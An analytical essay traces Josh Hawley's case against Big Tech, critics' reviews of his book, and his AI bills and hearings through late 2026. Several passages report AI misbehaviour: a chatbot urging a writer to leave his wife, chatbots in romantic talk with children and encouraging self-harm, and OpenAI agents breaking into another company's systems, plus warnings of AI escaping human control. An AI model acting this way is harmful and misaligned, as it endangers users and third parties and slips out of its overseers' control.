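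Hawley treats the 1912 election as the turning point, as David Kennedy had in his lectures. Woodrow Wilson defeated Roosevelt and, Hawley argues, made peace with big business. Corporations could stay large if government experts regulated them, and citizens would get prosperity and private choice instead of a share in power. Hawley calls this settlement "corporate liberalism" and relies heavily on the left-wing historian Martin Sklar to describe it. He now blames the same system for both worries of his earlier essays, economic concentration and the idea of liberty as self-development.

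Hawley argues that economic concentration is a political harm even when prices are low. He says it divides the country into a professional class and a working class, and leaves decisions to executives and officials whom ordinary people cannot influence. He thinks the technology companies are the latest and most powerful product of that system.

He then explains that these companies offer free services to attract huge numbers of users, record what they do and sell advertisers access to the people most likely to respond. Law & Liberty's *Strong Medicine on Big Tech* explains that information about what someone wanted last month loses value quickly, so the companies need users to keep coming back. Notifications, autoplay and posts that provoke outrage help with that. Hawley therefore sees privacy and addiction as parts of one problem, which is why so many of his remedies target behavioral advertising.

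Hemphill (2021), reviewing *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in the Journal of Markets & Morality, repeats Hawley's evidence that 28% of Americans in a 2019 survey said they were online "almost constantly" and that heavy social media use among teenagers is associated with poor sleep, isolation and depression. The survey figure covers all internet use, including work. The findings on teenagers are more worrying, but they do not by themselves show that social media caused the harm.

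Hawley devotes one of the book's longest chapters to censorship. His most striking source is a former Facebook employee, given the pseudonym Mike Gilgan, who alleged that the company suppressed conservative views and coordinated with Twitter and YouTube. At a Senate hearing in November 2020, Zuckerberg told Hawley that the companies shared information about security threats but did not coordinate their content policies. One anonymous witness is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Bernoff, a media analyst who would never vote for Hawley, reviewed the book mostly respectfully in *Josh Hawley's radical manifesto "The Tyranny of Big Tech"*, but wanted much more detail.

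Hawley begins his remedies with the screen limits he and his wife set for their family. Many of his legal remedies came from his bills, including Do Not Track, default time limits and the end of Section 230 immunity for companies that use behavioral advertising. He also wanted to make Google sell YouTube, make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and raise the minimum age for social media accounts from 13 to 16. He wanted the Justice Department to take charge of antitrust enforcement because he considered the FTC too close to the industry. He was still calling for a breakup four years later, in *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom* (2025).

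### Are these companies monopolies?

Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted many of Hawley's concerns about mental health but rejected his use of the word "monopoly". Feeney wrote that a monopoly is a sole seller, while the technology companies compete with one another in many markets. He added that people don't pay to use Google or Facebook.

American courts use a looser definition, under which a company can have monopoly power without being the only seller if it can control prices or exclude competitors. In August 2024, in the case Missouri had joined four years earlier, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. Google's paying customers are advertisers, and Mehta found that it could raise advertising prices without meaningful pressure from competitors.

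But the FTC lost its case against Facebook's parent company, Meta, in November 2025. After a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta held a monopoly, partly because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. So Hawley was right about Google in the market that mattered most, but his habit of calling all the companies monopolies was careless.

### The trouble with the history

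Gilad Edelman, who reviewed the book for *Wired*, took the remedies more seriously than the history. In a passage that Feeney quotes, he called Hawley's story interesting but said it "gets almost every important thing wrong". By 1912 Roosevelt accepted "good" trusts as long as he could regulate them, and a partner of the banker J.P. Morgan helped lead and fund his campaign. Edelman considered Wilson the real antimonopoly candidate. Wilson signed the Clayton Act, which strengthened antitrust law, in 1914. Edelman also faulted Hawley for skipping later decades of the twentieth century when the government did fight corporate concentration.

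The Claremont Review of Books supported Hawley's campaign against Big Tech but reached a similar verdict on Roosevelt. Its reviewer, who had also reviewed Hawley's 2008 book, pointed out that Roosevelt "cordially despised" Jefferson, even though Hawley attributes Jefferson's ideal of the independent farmer to Roosevelt. William Howard Taft, Roosevelt's successor, brought more antitrust suits in one term than Roosevelt had in nearly two. Hawley concedes that Roosevelt accepted large corporations as a natural stage of economic development, and that some of Roosevelt's later proposals, such as federal price-setting, were "perhaps more dubious". Even with these concessions, Hawley's contrast between Roosevelt and Wilson is unsound.

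The 1912 dispute still matters, even though Hawley's bills do not depend on who was right, because it involved an underlying choice between breaking up large companies and leaving them intact under expert supervision. Hawley attacks government by experts, yet his SMART Act would have let two federal agencies write rules for app design, and his first Section 230 bill would have had the FTC judge political neutrality. The SMART Act partly addressed this inconsistency by limiting the agencies' rules to three years, which would have left the final decision to Congress.

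### Would the remedies work?

Several reviewers agreed with Hawley's criticisms of Big Tech but were less confident in his remedies. Law & Liberty's reviewer called his proposals "untested and dangerous" and warned that lawsuits and lost advertising revenue could damage the whole industry. He preferred to wait for competitors such as Signal and Parler to grow, though Parler was an odd example because Apple and Amazon had just cut it off. Hemphill was more favorable. He doubted that new antitrust laws were necessary but endorsed giving the FTC more power over privacy. He also suggested that Do Not Track could let companies charge users less if they shared more data, but Hawley's ban on discriminating against people who opted out seems to rule that out.

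The sharpest disagreement was about Section 230. Feeney and Bernoff both argued that removing immunity would help Google and Facebook, because only very large companies could afford the legal costs. Hawley's 2020 bills partly address this objection, since they applied only to very large platforms. The Washington Free Beacon's *Can Josh Hawley Break the Internet?* raised another objection from the right, which the bills don't address. It argued that a platform that could be sued over its users' posts would probably remove more of them, including the conservative posts Hawley wanted to protect.

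The Free Beacon reviewer also found it confusing that Hawley condemned the attention business while complaining that monopolies kept competitors out of it. After a breakup, five smaller companies could still compete to make the most addictive app. Hawley's best reply is that he also wanted to restrict addictive features and behavioral advertising so that companies would have to compete in some other way, which a breakup alone would not achieve.

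## How did the critique of Big Tech become a policy on AI?

Hawley got his chance to work on AI in 2023, when he was the ranking member of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The chair was Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on two earlier technology bills. Both were former state attorneys general who thought Congress had failed on social media. They held three AI hearings between May and September.

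Much of Hawley's AI program came from his campaign against Big Tech, including its lawsuits, protection of children, control over personal data, hostility to China and distrust of the same companies. Licensing, federal testing and concern about jobs were new. None of the AI bills described below had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

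### Five principles

The main witness at the May 2023 hearing was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. He also asked whether political campaigns could use language models to predict and manipulate voters' opinions, and whether models trained on personal data would worsen the contest for people's attention.

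Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Hawley was doubtful, because agencies often end up serving the industries they regulate, and he suggested letting people sue the companies instead. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, but Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed that right.

Three weeks later he published five principles for AI legislation, listed in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), from Josh Hawley's office:

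- a right for individuals to sue companies over harm from AI models
- a ban on collecting sensitive personal data for AI without consent
- age limits that would stop companies from offering generative AI to children
- a block on AI chips and technology from China, and on American help for China's AI
- licenses for companies working on generative AI

Hawley had proposed weaker versions of the first four principles for social media. In 2020 he proposed letting users sue platforms that broke their own moderation promises, whereas the AI principle covered harm in general. His Do Not Track proposal would have let people opt out of data collection, while the AI principle would require companies to ask first. In his book he proposed raising the minimum age for social media to 16. His 2019 China bill covered Americans' data, and the new principle added chips and technical help.

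The fifth principle was new, and it is hard to reconcile with his book's attack on government by experts. He had also just told Altman that he distrusted agencies. The most likely explanation is that the hearing and Blumenthal persuaded him. A regulator can refuse a license before a dangerous system is released, whereas lawsuits come after the harm. Blumenthal later argued that private lawsuits were a good check on agencies captured by industry, which makes it easier to support both lawsuits and a regulator.

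In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Hawley said he was "very concerned" that rich companies would unite against AI rules as they had against social media bills. He wanted Congress to act before that happened.

### The Section 230 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have let people sue an online service, despite Section 230, when the claim involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, blocked the request, arguing that the bill would hold back American AI development. The bill expired in January 2025.

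Cruz had a point about the bill's breadth. It covered chatbots and also services that merely used generative AI, which large platforms were adding to many products by 2023. Companies could have spent years in court over which claims "involved" AI. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's answers even without the bill, because the chatbot's maker arguably writes them. Hawley had made a similar argument against Backpage.

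### "The same people"

The witnesses in July 2023 were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three warned about AI systems that escape human control. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Hawley spent most of his time on other topics.

Hawley first raised the ownership of AI companies. Press reports had put Google's investment in Anthropic at $300 million, for at least 10% of the company, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at close to 49%. Amodei said the Google figures sounded broadly correct but that Google controlled no board seats. Hawley then asked him to imagine Anthropic's model, Claude, built into Google Search, where it could help Google hold people's attention and sell them things. Amodei replied that Anthropic trained Claude to follow written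 principles. Hawley said what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology.

"It's all the same people," Hawley had said in his opening statement, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. That was only partly true, because OpenAI and Anthropic were new companies that had never run a social network. But they depended on the older companies for money and computing power, so his worry about concentrated power applied to them more easily than his specific complaints about feeds and censorship.

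Hawley also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips, and called for "strategic decoupling" from China. Later he suggested giving Americans a property right in their personal data and making AI companies pay for it. Bengio pointed out a practical problem with this: a model combines so many sources that it is not always possible to trace an output to one person's data.

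Hawley did not ask the witnesses what Congress should do first until near the end of the hearing. Russell wanted a regulatory agency and the power to pull dangerous systems off the market. Bengio wanted heavy investment in safety, and Amodei wanted mandatory testing. Two years later, Hawley sponsored a testing bill.

### The licensing framework

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for a broader law. Companies developing high-risk AI would need a license from a new independent body. They would also have to disclose their models' limitations, and people could sue them for harm. The framework also called for limits on the AI technology that adversaries such as China could obtain.

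Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed licensing at that month's hearing and compared it to a driver's license. His support is a reason for some suspicion, since a large company can afford a licensing process more easily than a new competitor can. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that audits and certifications could not replace liability because companies turn them into box-checking.

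Hawley pressed Smith about children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, which had earlier urged a *New York Times* writer to leave his wife. Hawley asked Smith to commit during the hearing to a higher minimum age and a real age check. Smith declined, saying that the writer had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft fixed the problem the next day, and that AI tutors could help teenagers with algebra. Hawley replied, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig."

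He also asked whether Microsoft engineers in China could see American children's data, the question he had been asking about TikTok since 2019. Smith said he did not believe so but would check.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the same hearing that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed AI law and would probably take "baby steps". Hawley and Blumenthal never turned their whole framework into a single bill. On the day of the hearing, Hawley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a narrower bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in federal elections, but it has not become law.

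### From ranking member to chair

In November 2024, Hawley won a second term, beating the Democrat Lucas Kunce by about 56% to 42%. Republicans also won the Senate, and in January 2025 he became chair of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism.

In January 2025, Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, his first AI bill of the year and his harshest on China. Days earlier, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors. The bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, and bar Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese institutions. Critics warned that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek's model.

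The bill bans the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed in China and borrows the penalties of export-control law, which go up to 20 years in prison. It does not mention DeepSeek or downloads, but a prosecutor could plausibly call a download an import. The critics were therefore right that the drafting was flawed, even if Hawley did not intend to jail ordinary users. The research ban would also cut Americans off from useful work that Chinese scientists publish openly.

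That summer he opposed a plan, backed by Cruz, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. His opposition was natural for a former attorney general who had investigated Google under state consumer law.

### Lawsuits and children

Hawley returned to personal data in July 2025, after a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books. A bill he wrote with Blumenthal would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works without permission to train AI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, quotes him calling the practice "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". Copyright had not been a large part of his case against social media, where users mostly post their own material.

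The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced that September with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product-liability claims for harm the systems cause. Hawley's office argues on its *AI* page that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and that AI should be no different. This bill comes closest to the right to sue he had proposed to Altman.

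In August 2025 Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said the passages were errors and that it had removed them. In September, parents told his subcommittee that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves.

The GUARD Act followed on October 28. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit or produce sexual content with minors. By December 2025 it had 11 cosponsors, including conservatives such as Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office.

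Hawley left a private right to sue out of this bill, even though he had told the July 2023 hearing that rights mean nothing if people can't enforce them in court. According to Roll Call's *senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025), he called the bill "incredibly modest" and cited the omission as a reason for companies to support it, but added that he thought other enforcement was needed. The bill also conflicts with his position on privacy, because companies would have to check every user's age and would probably collect more personal data to do so.

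### Testing and jobs

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the largest departure from Hawley's earlier work. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries. Developers would have to give the department access to their systems and could not release them without taking part in the program. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, a safeguard Hawley had also used in the SMART Act.

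Hawley's Big Tech bills did not address machines acting against their makers' wishes. In *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, he warned about products that worked exactly as the companies intended. The witnesses of 2023 had repeatedly told him that AI might act against its makers' wishes, and Amodei had recommended almost this remedy. Hawley also had his own moral objection, and in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference that September, he attacked "transhumanism", the ambition to surpass human limits through technology, as incompatible with the American idea of the dignity of ordinary people. By June 2026 he was writing in The Free Press under the headline "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It".

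Hawley's concern about jobs has a different origin. His five principles did not mention workers, but seven weeks later he put them first among his priorities. At the July 2023 hearing he read out the average hourly pay of contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, $1.46 to $3.74, and asked why the industry could not employ Americans and pay them well. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The testing bill also lists serious damage to "healthy labor markets" among the risks to evaluate.

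Hawley's social media bills barely addressed employment, mainly because Facebook and YouTube threatened people's attention more than their work. The concern for economic independence in his essays and his Roosevelt book better explains his interest in AI's effect on jobs, since workers are less independent when a machine can do their work. He also has a political reason to take up the issue, having presented himself as a champion of working-class voters.

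### AI agents and the White House

In 2026, Hawley's concern about control brought him into dispute with his own party. He also chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee formally responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 10, he used that post to open an inquiry into OpenAI, after the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into another company's computers. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

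Days later he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Republican leaders were not interested. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to "smother American innovation" and that President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. On September 29, Trump announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding".

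Hawley held a hearing on AI agents the next day and said Altman had declined to appear. OpenAI responded that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company was already working with Congress, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans talked about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would allow uncontrolled AI agents in its own economy.

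This objection is awkward for Hawley, who has spent years warning about China. His answer has been to restrict China's access to technology while regulating American companies. Amodei made the same case in 2023, saying that supply chain controls would give the United States "breathing room" for strict safety rules. The argument depends on the controls working. If Chinese companies can build comparable systems anyway, American rules put American companies at a disadvantage. That would not make the rules wrong, because an American company that loses control of its agents is a danger to Americans regardless of what China does.

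Hawley's remedy was again liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. With Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, he introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against computer hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes two kinds of civil and criminal liability:

- Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
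- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

The bill addresses a gap in the law. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a machine chose the target. Under the bill, liability depends on what the people behind the agent knew and did. The bill is also milder than Hawley's slogan. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain serious harms even if it had been careful. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, developers could avoid liability by showing that their precautions were reasonable.

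### Data centers

Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 midterm elections, so Hawley will give up his chairmanships in January. The week after the elections, he posted a list on X of what the party should do in its last six weeks in control, including a "MORATORIUM on data centers". He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to Merino's *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (2026).

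Hawley's call for a pause was about electricity bills more than AI safety. His spokesperson told Merino that the pause should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's rates. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, had proposed a pause while Congress worked on AI regulation. Hawley had already introduced two narrower bills in 2026. The GRID Act, with Blumenthal, would require data centers to use their own power sources, and the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act would end special tax breaks for building them in low-income areas.

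Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed for Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), agreed that ordinary customers should not pay for the industry's expansion but called a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly". He preferred to charge developers for the extra power plants and transmission lines they need. This approach, which is close to what the GRID Act would do, would solve the problem Hawley's spokesperson described without stopping construction everywhere.
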